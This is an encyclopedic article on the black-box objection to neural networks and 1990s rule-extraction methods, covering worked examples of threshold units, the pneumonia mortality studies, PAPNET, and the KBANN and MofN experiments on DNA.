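# The black-box objection and rule extraction from neural networks in the 1990s

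## What a trained network is and what it means to extract rules from it

Rule extraction means translating a trained neural network into a description a person can read, usually a set of if-then rules or a decision tree. Research on it began in the late 1980s, when networks were starting to give accurate predictions in fields such as medical diagnosis, but users had no readable account of how an input led to an output. An early survey, *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994), described networks as "black boxes" whose decisions nobody could explain. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, dates the first extraction method to 1988 and reports many more in the 1990s, followed by a decline and a revival in recent years.

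Most of the methods apply to feedforward networks that sort cases into classes, such as patients with and without heart disease. Some researchers instead extracted finite automata from recurrent networks, which process sequences and carry information from one step to the next. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string symbol by symbol and moves between a fixed number of states.

### Units, weights and training

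A feedforward network consists of simple processing units in layers. Each unit has an activation, a number that typically lies between 0 and 1. The activations of the input units encode the features of a case, such as a patient's sex or a test result, and the activations of the output units give the answer. Signals pass from the inputs towards the outputs along connections, and each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that multiplies the signal. In the notation of Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the net input to unit i is

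net_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j + θ_i

Here a_j is the activation of unit j, w_ij is the weight from unit j to unit i, and θ_i is an adjustable constant called the bias or threshold.

The simplest unit has an activation of 1 when its net input is above zero and 0 otherwise. A threshold term of −9 therefore means that the weighted inputs must add up to more than 9 before the unit switches on. Training by gradient requires a smooth curve instead of a step, and networks of the period commonly used a sigmoid, or S-shaped, function such as a = 1/(1 + e^(−net)). This function gives an activation of 0.5 for a net input of 0, 0.993 for 5 and 0.007 for −5, so away from zero it behaves much like a threshold.

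A designer can place hidden units between the input and output layers. The designer chooses how many there are, but training determines what each one responds to. A network without hidden units can separate two classes only by a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. It cannot, for example, turn an output unit on when exactly one of two inputs is on. This requires w1 + θ > 0 and w2 + θ > 0, which together give w1 + w2 + 2θ > 0. It also requires θ ≤ 0, so that the unit stays off when both inputs are off. But then w1 + w2 + θ is also above zero, and the unit wrongly comes on when both inputs are on. Two hidden units are enough to solve this. One comes on for "x1 and not x2", the other for "x2 and not x1", and the output unit comes on when either does.

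The usual training method was backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, presented as a way to train networks with hidden units. The algorithm runs a training case through the network and uses a cost function C to compare the output with the known answer. For every weight w, it then computes the derivative ∂C/∂w, the rate at which C changes as w increases, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces C. For weights into the output units, the derivative follows directly from the error. For a hidden unit, the algorithm passes the error backwards by summing the error signals of the units that the hidden unit feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. Repeating this process many times over the training cases brings the cost down.

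Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams reported that hidden units came to represent important features of the task. Baron recounts that one of their networks learned the relationships in two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relation such as "father", it had to produce the right relative. After training, one hidden unit encoded nationality, another generation and a third the branch of the family.

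### Rules, trees and programs that could show their reasoning

The standard of comparison for neural networks was the expert system, a program that applied if-then rules obtained from human specialists. The best-known example in medicine, MYCIN, dated from the 1970s and advised physicians on infections. One of its rules was that if an organism's Gram stain was negative and its shape was coccus (spherical), then the organism was *Neisseria*, with a certainty factor of 0.8. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a physician could question the program. If the physician typed WHY in reply to one of MYCIN's questions, the program displayed the rule it was using, in English, and separated the conditions already established from those still open. If the physician typed HOW, it displayed the rules behind an earlier conclusion, or a note that the physician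 had entered the fact.

This kind of explanation was easy to produce because the program displayed the same rules it ran on. But MYCIN had no record of why a rule was medically true. Members of the project acknowledged in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that this was a particular handicap in teaching, where the user might not already know the rules. Still, a trained network had nothing comparable to display.

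Researchers hoped to extract two main kinds of rules from networks. A conjunctive rule fires only when all its conditions hold, as in "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then y". An m-of-n rule fires when at least m of its n conditions hold. Any m-of-n rule can be rewritten as a set of conjunctive rules, but the set may be large. For example, "at least 5 of these 10 conditions" becomes 252 conjunctive rules, one for each way of choosing five conditions from ten.

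A decision tree arranges the conditions as a sequence of tests. Craven gives an invented tree for heart disease as an example. The first test concerns the patient's resting electrocardiogram, and later tests on some branches concern sex and whether cholesterol exceeds 200. Each path ends in a leaf labelled "disease" or "okay" and amounts to a conjunctive rule.

Algorithms such as Quinlan's C4.5 learn trees directly from data. For a group of cases in which a proportion p_j belongs to class j, C4.5 measures the remaining uncertainty as −Σ p_j log2 p_j. This is 1 bit for a group split evenly between two classes and 0 for a group of one class only. In its basic form, the algorithm picks the test that reduces this quantity most on average, splits the cases by that test and repeats the process on each part. It then prunes branches to avoid fitting chance patterns in the training data. Craven argues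 that a network can still be worth training when readability matters, because on some problems networks predict better than the common tree and rule learners, and on others, such as tasks with sequences, few such learners can represent the solution at all.

### A network small enough to read by hand

Craven introduces extraction with a network that has no hidden units. Five inputs, each true (1) or false (0), feed one threshold unit. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and the threshold term is −9, so the output y is 1 when

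6x1 + 4x2 + 4x3 + 0x4 − 4x5 − 9 > 0

A conjunctive rule is valid if its conditions keep this sum above zero whatever values the other inputs take. Let x1 and x2 be true and x5 false. The fixed part of the sum is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. Of the two free inputs, x3 adds either 0 or 4 and x4 adds nothing, so the sum lies between 1 and 5 and the output is always 1. (Craven gives 6 as the most that x3 and x4 can add together. With weights of 4 and 0 the correct figure is 4, and the rule is valid either way.) The same calculation yields two more valid rules and shows what happens to shorter ones:

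| Conditions that hold | Lowest sum | Highest sum | Valid rule for y = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| x1, x2, not x5 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| x1, x3, not x5 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| x1 and any one of x2, x3, not x5 | −3 | 5 | No |
| Any two of x2, x3, not x5, with x1 free | −5 | 5 | No |

Removing one condition from any of the three valid rules leaves one of the pairs in the last two rows. For each of those pairs, some setting of the free inputs makes the sum negative, so none of the three rules can be shortened.

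A small change of variables shows that the three rules are also complete. Let k be the number of conditions that hold among x2, x3 and not x5. Since −4x5 equals 4 × (not x5) − 4, the sum becomes 6x1 + 4k − 13. With x1 false it never exceeds 12 − 13 = −1, and the output stays at 0. With x1 true it is 4k − 7, which is −3 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2. The output is therefore 1 exactly when x1 holds together with at least two of the other three conditions:

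y if x1 and 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}

The three conjunctive rules are the three ways of picking two conditions out of three. The one-line rule agrees with the network on all 32 inputs, eight of which turn the output on. It also shows that x4 is irrelevant. A decision tree that tests one input at a time needs six tests to express the same function, while a tree that allows m-of-n tests needs two.

The rules would stay the same if a sigmoid unit replaced the threshold unit, provided that an activation above 0.5 counts as "true". Extracted rules always describe a network together with a decision procedure of this kind. With several classes, the usual procedure is to choose the class whose output unit has the highest activation.

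### What hidden units change

In the five-input network, each input has one weight, whose sign gives the direction of the input's effect and whose size gives its strength. The calculation above depends on this, and it no longer works when a network has hidden units, for reasons that Craven sets out.

One difficulty is the number of parameters. A network with 50 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output has 521 weights and threshold terms, and according to Craven, typical networks of the time had hundreds or thousands. A more basic difficulty is that an input may not always push the output in the same direction. In the two-input network described earlier, switching on x1 turns the output on if x2 is off and turns it off if x2 is on. No single weight expresses this non-monotonic effect.

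The hidden units may also be hard to name. Hinton (1986) defines a distributed representation as one in which each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. For example, three hidden units might encode three diseases as on-on-off, on-off-on and off-on-on, so each unit is on for two diseases. A rule that begins "if hidden unit 1 is on" may be correct, but its condition doesn't match any concept a physician uses.

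Some hidden units are easier to interpret, as the family-tree network showed. Baron also describes a network that Bochereau and Bourgine trained to choose the opening call in bridge, in which four hidden units had each specialised in one suit. But the procedures for interpreting such units were specific to one problem, and Baron presents rule extraction as the search for a general method.

### The extraction task and three classes of method

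Craven defines the task as producing, from a trained network and its training data, a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". When the inputs and outputs are discrete, an exact description always exists, because one can list every possible input with the network's output. But this list has 32 rows for five yes-or-no inputs and more than a billion for 30. The difficulty is finding a description that is short enough to read and still has high fidelity, meaning that it gives the same answer as the network on nearly all cases. Fidelity differs from accuracy, the share of cases a model answers correctly, because a faithful description also reproduces the network's mistakes.

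*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced what became the standard classification of methods, which groups them by how much of the network's internal structure they use. Another of Craven's examples, a network with five inputs and three hidden units, illustrates the difference.

A decompositional method extracts rules for each hidden and output unit from that unit's weights, then combines them. In the example, it finds that hidden unit h1 is on when x1 and x2 hold, h2 is on when x2, x3 and x4 hold, h3 is on when x5 holds, and the output is on when any hidden unit is on. Substitution gives the final rule: y if (x1 and x2) or (x2 and x3 and x4) or x5.

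A pedagogical method writes rules that relate the network's inputs directly to its outputs, without writing rules for individual units. For instance, it may use the network as an oracle, presenting inputs it chooses and recording the outputs until it can state the same final rule without mentioning h1, h2 or h3.

Eclectic methods combine information from inside the network with learning from its inputs and outputs. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, places DEDEC, a method by Tickle, Orlowski and Diederich, in this class. According to Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, DEDEC uses the network's weights to rank the inputs by importance, selects clusters of cases based on the important inputs, and passes these clusters to an ordinary rule learner.

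The terms "local" and "global" are used differently today than in the older literature. Craven called decompositional methods "local" because they work on one unit at a time, and called methods that relate inputs directly to outputs "global". El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe the current usage, in which a local explanation accounts for the decision on one input and a global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model. A rule set built unit by unit for an entire network therefore comes from a method Craven would call local, but is now considered a global explanation.

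## The objection that neural networks are black boxes, from the late 1980s

Medical researchers took up neural networks quickly after the publication of backpropagation in 1986. Dybowski, in *Neural Computation in Medicine*, reports that the number of articles on them in Medline, a database of medical research, rose from 2 in 1990 to 473 in 1998. Critics objected that the networks were black boxes. Dybowski and Gant (2001), in *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks*, divide this criticism into two claims, that a non-specialist cannot follow how a network gets from a patient's data to its output, and that this makes the output unacceptable. They accept that a trained network with hidden units is very hard to interpret, but dispute that this makes it unfit for use.

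In medicine, Jeremy Wyatt raised the objection with Hart in 1990 and again in a comment in *The Lancet* in 1995. Some people who trained networks for medical use agreed that their opacity was a weakness. Machine learning researchers had their own version of the complaint, which was older than backpropagation. Craven quotes Michalski's 1983 "comprehensibility postulate", that a learning program should produce symbolic descriptions similar to those a human expert would give after seeing the same cases.

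### What the critics wanted to know

"Black box" covered several complaints, and a remedy for one of them could leave the others untouched.

Some critics wanted to check a system before anyone relied on it. Craven calls this validation and considers it especially important in fields such as medical diagnosis, where people have to trust the system. Validation requires a description of the whole model, because the checker is looking for errors nobody has suspected yet. Dybowski and Gant mention two suitable kinds of description. One is a summary of how each input affects the output, which the coefficients provide in a simple logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. The other is a finite set of if-then rules covering everything the model can do.

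A physician treating a patient may only want an explanation of one decision, which Craven points out doesn't require a complete description of the model. Dybowski and Gant describe such an explanation as a chain of inference whose steps mean something to the user, which is roughly what MYCIN displayed in reply to WHY and HOW. US law required consumer lenders to give reasons for individual refusals. But an explanation that is correct for one patient may reveal little about how the system will handle the next.

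Scientific discovery is a separate purpose. A network may pick up a relationship in the data whose importance nobody had recognised, but researchers can learn from it only if they can extract it in readable form. Dybowski and Gant suggest coronary heart disease as an example. Researchers had identified many genetic and environmental factors behind its uneven distribution around the world, but not how these factors interact. A network combined with rule extraction might show the interactions. A misleading rule does less damage here because no patient's treatment has to depend on the network.

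Craven adds two reasons that matter mainly to the people who build the system. Seeing what a model has learned can help them choose better inputs. It can also help them refine the rough rules they supplied at the start, since they need to read the corrections that training has made. In a 1999 study of mammograms, for example, Huo and colleagues found that their network for classifying breast lesions as benign or malignant relied heavily on a single feature of the X-ray image. The network performed better once they combined it with a one-step rule.

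Craven's list leaves out legal responsibility, which doctors and hospitals had to consider. Even with a readable rule set, it is only partly clear who must legally pay when a network's error injures a patient.

### The pneumonia study

One medical research project shows what the demand for checking could involve. In the 1990s, a group from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home instead of going into hospital. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the kind of model they were looking for. Ideally, a physician could apply it on paper, using only a few findings about the patient. It also had to be very reliable when it labelled a patient "low risk". The clinicians in the group thought the death rate among patients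 given this label should be no more than about 1%.

Ambrosino and colleagues reached this target with a program that learned if-then rules. They weighted labelling a patient who died "low risk" 30 times as heavily as labelling a survivor "high risk". The resulting rules labelled 1,521 test patients low risk, of whom 15 died. Overall accuracy, which was the wrong measure for this purpose, was only 45%, against 90% when both errors counted equally, because the rules now labelled most survivors high risk.

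Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, then compared eight kinds of model, including a neural network with eight hidden units. They used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. They trained the models on 9,847 of these cases and tested them on the other 4,352. Each model picked out a given fraction of the test patients as likely survivors, and the researchers counted how many of those had died. For fractions between 10% and 60%, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. The neural network, logistic regression and a tree-like model called a hierarchical mixture of experts shared the lowest error rates. The researchers estimated that they would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million test cases, depending on the comparison, to distinguish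 logistic regression reliably from the other models.

The models differed much more in size:

| Model | Patient findings used | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on findings chosen by a causal-discovery method | 9 | 10 |
| Bayesian network | 6 | 111 |
| Hierarchical mixture of experts | 20 | 127 |
| Simple Bayes | 20 | 136 |
| Rule learner (average of six rule sets) | 41 | 475 |
| Neural network | 46 | about 600 |

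The rule learner's parameters are the conditions in its rules. It needed 204 rules on average, and when several disagreed about a patient, it combined them by a weighted vote. A physician could easily read any one rule, but working out what the whole set would do was harder. Cooper and colleagues wrote that it was difficult to inspect what the network had learned and to add medical knowledge that was missing from the training data. They did not report a decision against using the network.

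*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) later reported that the rule learner had found a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients with a history of asthma than among other patients. Caruana had also been an author of the 1997 comparison. The pattern was real, but it reflected treatment. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. A model that relied on this pattern could recommend sending some of the most vulnerable patients home.

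Caruana and colleagues recall that the researchers judged the networks too risky for a clinical trial and went ahead with logistic regression. The researchers could have handled the asthma pattern by dropping the asthma input or retraining the network without asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns they hadn't found. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the asthma weight in that model and change it.

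When Caruana and colleagues trained a new, readable model on the same 14,199 patients, it also treated asthma as lowering the risk, so the pattern is certainly in the data. The account of the decision against the networks is a recollection, and neither the 1995 paper nor the 1997 comparison mentions that decision or the asthma rule.

Caruana and colleagues infer that the old network had learned the pattern, reasoning that if the rule learner found it, the network must have too. They could have checked this without understanding the weights, by switching the asthma input on and off for the test patients and comparing the predicted risks, but they cite no such check. This method would only have helped with a pattern somebody already suspected. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later summary of this work, the researchers say they "believe"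 the network had also learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease. They had not known this in the 1990s because the rule learner produced no rules about either.

It is also unclear how much accuracy the project gave up. Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. They recall that the network scored 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and led by about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. Their results table for the 14,199 has no entry for the network, and the 1997 comparison had found no reliable difference in error rates on those patients.

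The project's researchers remained interested in networks. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) tested 11 models on a newer group of patients, including people treated at home. A neural network best predicted death and other severe outcomes. The researchers estimated how using it would affect the cost and quality of care, and argued for seeking the highest possible predictive performance.

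### Whether good test results are enough

Dybowski and Gant argue for using neural networks without an explanation. People would generally approve of using a statistical model for prediction if it was a reasonable choice for the problem and extensive tests, including tests on new patients, showed acceptable accuracy over a wide range of cases. Somebody would have to keep monitoring its performance. Neural networks are also statistical models, so they ask why networks should have to meet a different standard. They make an exception for discovery, where a prediction without a readable description is of little use.

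A model that called patients with asthma low risk would have scored well when tested on the pneumonia data, because those in the test group had received the same intensive care as those in the training group. Cooper and colleagues recognised the general problem in 1997: all their patients had been in hospital, so they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. According to Caruana and colleagues, this assumption was false for patients with asthma.

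A trial could test the assumption directly. Cooper and colleagues thought it unethical to assign patients to home or hospital at random, but suggested randomly giving some physicians access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other physicians' patients. This would provide much stronger evidence than a score on old records, but it would also expose patients to any errors in the model, so Caruana and colleagues wanted to be able to inspect a model before a trial began. The performance argument is weakest where a model's advice would change the treatment that produced its training data.

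Another reply is that doctors already depend on things they don't understand. An expert interviewed in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* (2019) calls the black-box problem "a myth", partly because clinicians use magnetic resonance imaging without knowing how it works. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the physicists and engineers who build a scanner know how it produces an image, while the people who train a network usually can't explain how it reaches an answer.

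Human judgement is a better comparison. In *Artificial neural networks: practical considerations for clinical application*, Gant, Rodway and Wyatt (2001) observe that experienced pathologists recognise important features in a tissue sample at once, and that most would admit they can't explain how. They conclude that, since medicine accepts such people as decision-makers, it is "probably of no consequence" that networks are black boxes. This is a striking conclusion from Wyatt, given his earlier criticism. It also conflicts with the chapter's own requirements for predictive models, which become stricter as the stakes rise. Even a model that guides low-risk tests or treatments for individual patients has to be explicit and come with explanations.

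In a 1995 comment, Wyatt had raised the more basic question of whether networks were accurate enough to be worth the trouble. He cited StatLog, a large European project that had compared five neural methods with 19 statistical and decision-tree methods on 22 data sets. A neural method was the most accurate on only one set, while traditional statistical methods won on 15, including all three medical sets. StatLog's editors took a more favourable view, writing that carefully used networks came first or close to first in nearly all cases. Both accounts can be true, because a method can regularly come close to first but rarely win. But there is little reason to accept an unreadable model if a readable one performs about as well, and some critics concluded that one should use simple models from the start.

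### Who answers for a mistake

Gant and colleagues also examined what would happen under UK law if a network harmed a patient. A doctor accused of negligence can argue that a responsible body of medical opinion would have acted the same way. This leaves room for honest disagreement, for example over whether a blurred lung scan shows a blood clot. Networks have no equivalent body of professional opinion to support them. Developers train each network for one task, often with no comparable network to measure it against, and Gant and colleagues expected the law to allow it much less leeway than a person.

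An injured patient might instead sue the manufacturer. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes the producer of a defective product liable even without negligence. It wasn't clear that a network counted as a product, since the Act covered hardware but not software alone. The Act gives producers a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time would not have allowed them to discover the defect. Gant and colleagues point out that no producer could be expected to find a defect in a network, because nobody knows how it arrives at its results. If courts accepted this, the patient's claim could fail because the network was opaque. Extracted rules could weaken the defence by giving the manufacturer a way to look for defects. Gant and colleagues knew of no court case about a medical network, so they could only predict how the Act would apply.

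They wanted a regulatory body to assess and supervise networks, and suggested that hospitals set up departments to monitor them, much as pathology laboratories control the quality of their tests. Someone had to be responsible for retraining, which a network might need as better data became available. This proposal had little to do with extracting rules, and hospitals would have the same work to do even with a network that everyone could read.

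### Whether the objection kept networks out of use

There is little direct evidence that the black-box objection kept neural networks out of clinical use. The pneumonia project is one reported case, known from a recollection. Gant and colleagues list 18 applications of networks from 1999 and 2000, many of which had outperformed clinicians or standard statistics, and ask why so few such systems had reached patients. They mainly blame the lack of an accepted structure for assessing, monitoring and approving them, and add that the black-box nature of networks increased people's unease. They also knew of no randomised trial of how networks affected clinical practice, so a cautious hospital had good reason to wait whether or not it cared about explanations.

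The best-known network in clinical use, PAPNET, was as opaque as the others. It helped laboratories screen cervical smears for early signs of cancer. A technician screening by hand has to search thousands of cells on each slide for the few abnormal ones. PAPNET scanned the slide, used two neural networks to pick out the cells or groups of cells that looked most suspicious, photographed them and recorded their positions. A pathologist then examined the pictures, checked the slide under a microscope if necessary, and made the diagnosis.

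Because of this division of labour, a pathologist could check a suspicious cell by looking at it, without knowing the network's reasons for selecting it. The arrangement offered less protection against missed cancers, since a pathologist who relied on the pictures would not see cells that the networks had not selected. Laboratories had to depend on test results for that kind of error. According to Gant and colleagues, studies found PAPNET at least as effective as manual screening and probably slightly better, and some suggested that it missed fewer cancers.

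Many European laboratories began to use the service, but by 2001 it was no longer on the market. Gant and colleagues give commercial reasons for this. The company charged a considerable fee per test, which some laboratories could not recover through greater efficiency. Its marketing allegedly implied that human screeners might miss cancers, which angered American pathologists. The company later went into liquidation.

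## Reading rules from weights and units, 1988 to 1997

The earliest extraction methods, from 1988, came out of work on expert systems. Gallant proposed "connectionist expert systems", in which a trained network replaced hand-written rules. Saito and Nakano trained a network for medical diagnosis. Both methods searched for conjunctive rules and limited the number of conditions per rule to keep the search manageable, but they checked candidate rules differently.

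### Testing a rule on the whole network

Saito and Nakano's method was pedagogical because it did not examine individual units. As Craven describes it, the program considered only combinations of conditions that occurred in the training cases, and it tested each candidate rule by running the network twice. In the first run, it switched on only the inputs that the rule required to be on. In the second, it also switched on the inputs that the rule required to be off. The program accepted the rule if the network gave the rule's diagnosis in the first run but not in the second.

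This test could accept rules that were too general. Suppose a network outputs diagnosis y only when x1 is on and x2, x3 and x4 are all off. If the program allows at most two "off" conditions per rule, it may try the rule "if x1 and not x2 and not x3, then y". In the first run, x4 is off because the rule doesn't mention it, and the network outputs y. In the second run, x2 and x3 are on, and the network no longer outputs y. The program accepts the rule, although it is wrong for a patient with x1 and x4 on and the other two off.

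Towell and Shavlik (1993) report in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that Saito and Nakano extracted more than 400 rules for just one of their network's 23 outputs, even with a limit of four conditions per rule.

Gallant's test was stricter. In a 1993 version that Craven describes, the program fixes the inputs named in the rule and lets every other input take any allowed value. It calculates the range of activations this permits for each hidden unit, then uses those ranges to calculate the range of the output. It accepts the rule only if every value in the output range gives the predicted answer. For a network without hidden units, this means calculating the lowest and highest sums, as in the earlier five-input example.

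With hidden units, the calculated range can be too wide, because the program treats the units as independent. Suppose one hidden unit is on when x1 is on, another is on when x1 is off, and the output is on when either is, so the output is always on. If x1 is free, each hidden unit can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the program allows for the impossible case in which both are 0. It can confirm "if x1, then y" and "if not x1, then y", but not that y always holds. Gallant's test therefore never accepts an invalid rule, but it may return rules with unnecessary conditions.

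Setiono and Liu argue in *NeuroLinear* that neither system really extracted rules from a network, because both tried to explain particular outcomes. But Craven counts both as rule extraction.

### Searching the weights of one unit

*Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) presented a decompositional method called KT. For each hidden and output unit, KT searches for sets of incoming connections whose combined weights are large enough to switch the unit on. It can produce rules for and against a conclusion. Fu tested it on a network that detected wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, from infrared sensor data. *Rule generation from neural networks* (Fu, 1994) gave formal definitions for this kind of interpretation and proved the algorithm sound.

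The search depends on the assumption that every unit is either nearly on or nearly off, so that a connection carries either its full weight or nothing. An input with a positive weight can only help to switch the unit on, so the program can skip rules that require that input to be off. Craven calculates that this reduces the number of possible conjunctive rules for n inputs from 3^n to 2^n. For ten inputs, that is 1,024 instead of 59,049, though the number still doubles with each added input.

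Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version of this search, SUBSET, as a baseline for their new method. They called it a "straw man", but also considered such algorithms the best in the published literature. The five-input unit introduced at the beginning can illustrate the search. Its weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and its threshold term is −9, which Towell and Shavlik would call a bias of 9.

SUBSET first lists the sets of positive weights that add up to more than the bias. These are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, which each sum to 10, and {x1, x2, x3}, which sums to 14. For each set, it then searches for the smallest groups of negative weights that could cancel the surplus. The first two sets exceed the bias by 1, so x5, with its weight of −4, is enough to switch the unit off. The third exceeds it by 5, so x5 is not enough. Finally, SUBSET writes a rule for each positive set, adding the condition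 that no cancelling group is fully on. This gives the same three conjunctive rules as before.

A unit in a realistic network has far too many such sets to list, so Towell and Shavlik limited how many SUBSET could collect. The extracted rules therefore covered only part of what the network did. The rules were also repetitive, and many groups of them were m-of-n rules written out at length. In one small example, four rules with three conditions each amounted to "3 of {B, C, D, not E}". Towell and Shavlik decided to search for m-of-n rules directly.

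### Putting rules into a network before training

Their method, MofN, was the last of three stages. A program called KBANN first turned existing rules, which could be incomplete or partly wrong, into a network. Backpropagation then corrected the network using examples, and MofN extracted the corrected rules.

In *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, Shavlik (1992) illustrates the first stage with three rules: a holds if b and c hold, b holds if d, e and f hold, and c holds if f and g hold. KBANN makes a an output unit, b and c hidden units, and the remaining facts input units. It turns each condition into a connection with a large weight and sets the bias so that a unit comes on only when all the conditions of its rule hold. For instance, with weights of 4 from d, e and f and a bias of 10, unit b comes on when all three conditions hold, because the weights add up to 12,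 but not when only two do. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN adds hidden units for the alternatives. It also adds connections with weights at or near zero, which training can strengthen if the rules have left something out. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules.

The hidden units in such a network have names from the start, and MofN relies on those names still being correct after training. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings usually stayed quite stable in their trained networks, but acknowledged earlier work suggesting that this might not hold in general.

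Good starting rules helped most when there were few training examples. Shavlik reports that Towell damaged a set of rules to see how much error KBANN could tolerate. He could make the rules 50% longer with superfluous conditions before KBANN did worse than an ordinary network. When he deleted conditions instead, the limit was 25%, so KBANN was better at discarding wrong knowledge than at discovering what was missing.

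### The six steps of MofN

SUBSET treats every connection separately. MofN assumes that connections with similar weights are interchangeable, so that only the number of active connections in each group matters. For each hidden and output unit, it proceeds as follows:

1. It groups the incoming connections by weight, repeatedly merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
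2. It gives all connections in a group the group's average weight.
3. It removes groups that cannot affect whether the unit is on, and groups that make no difference to the unit for any training example.
4. It keeps the remaining weights fixed and retrains the biases, since the earlier steps may have changed when the unit comes on. It also makes the sigmoid steeper, so that units behave more like switches.
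5. It writes each unit as one rule, which fires if the weighted count of true conditions exceeds the bias.
6. Where possible, it replaces the weights and the bias with plain m-of-n conditions.

Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier conference paper, demonstrate this on a unit with seven incoming connections. The weights from A, C and F are close to 6, and those from B, D, E and G are close to 1. After the first two steps, the three large weights are all 6.1 and the four small ones all 1.1. Shavlik gives the arithmetic for step 3, with a bias of 11. If only one of A, C and F is on, the total is at most 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, and the unit stays off. If two are on, they contribute 12.2 by themselves, and the unit comes on. The four small connections never matter, so MofN removes them. The biases need no adjustment in this case, and the final rule is

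Z if 2 of {A, C, F}

Simplification is harder when more than one group remains. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a rule that fires when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among {B, C, D, E}, plus 3.5 times the number among {X, Y, Z}, exceeds 10. The total exceeds 10 with two true conditions from the first group, one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second. MofN writes one rule for each of these three cases. If it would need more than five rules, it leaves the weighted rule as it is.

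### Two experiments with DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology for which biologists had already written down approximate rules. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where the protein RNA polymerase binds to start expressing a gene. The data set had 106 DNA sequences, half of them promoters. Each sequence had 57 positions, and each position needed four input units, one for each nucleotide (A, G, T or C), for a total of 228. The 14 starting rules came from the biological literature and required exact matches. They identified none of the promoters, so they classified only the 53 other sequences correctly.

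The second problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps when making a protein and the parts it removes. Towell and Shavlik randomly chose 1,000 of the 3,190 available examples because their computing capacity was limited. They started from 21 textbook rules, which classified 61% of the examples correctly.

They compared MofN with SUBSET and three methods that did not use a network. C4.5, the tree learner described earlier, learned from the examples alone. LINUS gave C4.5 extra inputs that recorded which conclusions of the starting rules held. EITHER modified the starting rules directly to fit the examples. They tested every method on sequences not used in training, except EITHER, whose results they took from a thesis by one of its developers. EITHER could not handle negation, so it had no results on splice junctions.

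On promoters, the MofN rules were significantly more accurate than the rules from all four other methods, and not significantly different in accuracy from the networks. On splice junctions, MofN, C4.5, LINUS and the networks did not differ significantly, and only SUBSET did much worse. The evidence that training a network first led to better rules therefore came only from the promoter problem, which had 106 examples.

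Towell and Shavlik offered a reason why promoters suited their method. Hydrogen bonds can form between the DNA and the protein at several places, and a promoter may work if enough of them form, regardless of which ones. An m-of-n rule expresses this directly, while the other methods needed many conjunctive rules. Towell and Shavlik expected those methods to do better on problems suited to such rules.

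| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 106 | 1,000 |
| Fidelity of MofN rules | 99% | 93% |
| Fidelity of SUBSET rules | 87% | 86% |
| Number of SUBSET rules | 322 | 364 |
| Conditions in SUBSET rules | 1,582 | 1,072 |

The fidelity figures were measured on training examples, so they don't show how closely the rules matched the network on new sequences. The 99% also seems slightly too high, since Towell and Shavlik report 98% agreement when the network was right and much lower agreement when it was wrong.

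MofN produced fewer rules than the biologists had started with and about the same number of conditions. But Towell and Shavlik counted the rules before the last step, which can split one rule into several. For promoters, they printed nine rules extracted from a network with about 3,000 connections, and called them "somewhat murky". Eight of the nine describe the two regions where the protein binds, and five of those eight still contain numerical weights. One of the five adds 4.0 for each match with a pattern of five nucleotides and 1.5 for each match with another pattern, subtracts 1.5 for each match with a third, and fires if the total exceeds 10. Biologists already used tables of weights to describe such sequences, so this was less strange to them than it might seem.

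None of the extracted rules used the starting rules about "conformation", the twist of the DNA helix. EITHER had dropped these too, and LINUS rarely used them. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the nucleotides outside the two binding regions mattered less than biologists had proposed. Some researchers hoped to make this kind of discovery by reading networks, and the agreement between methods makes it less likely that MofN had lost the information.

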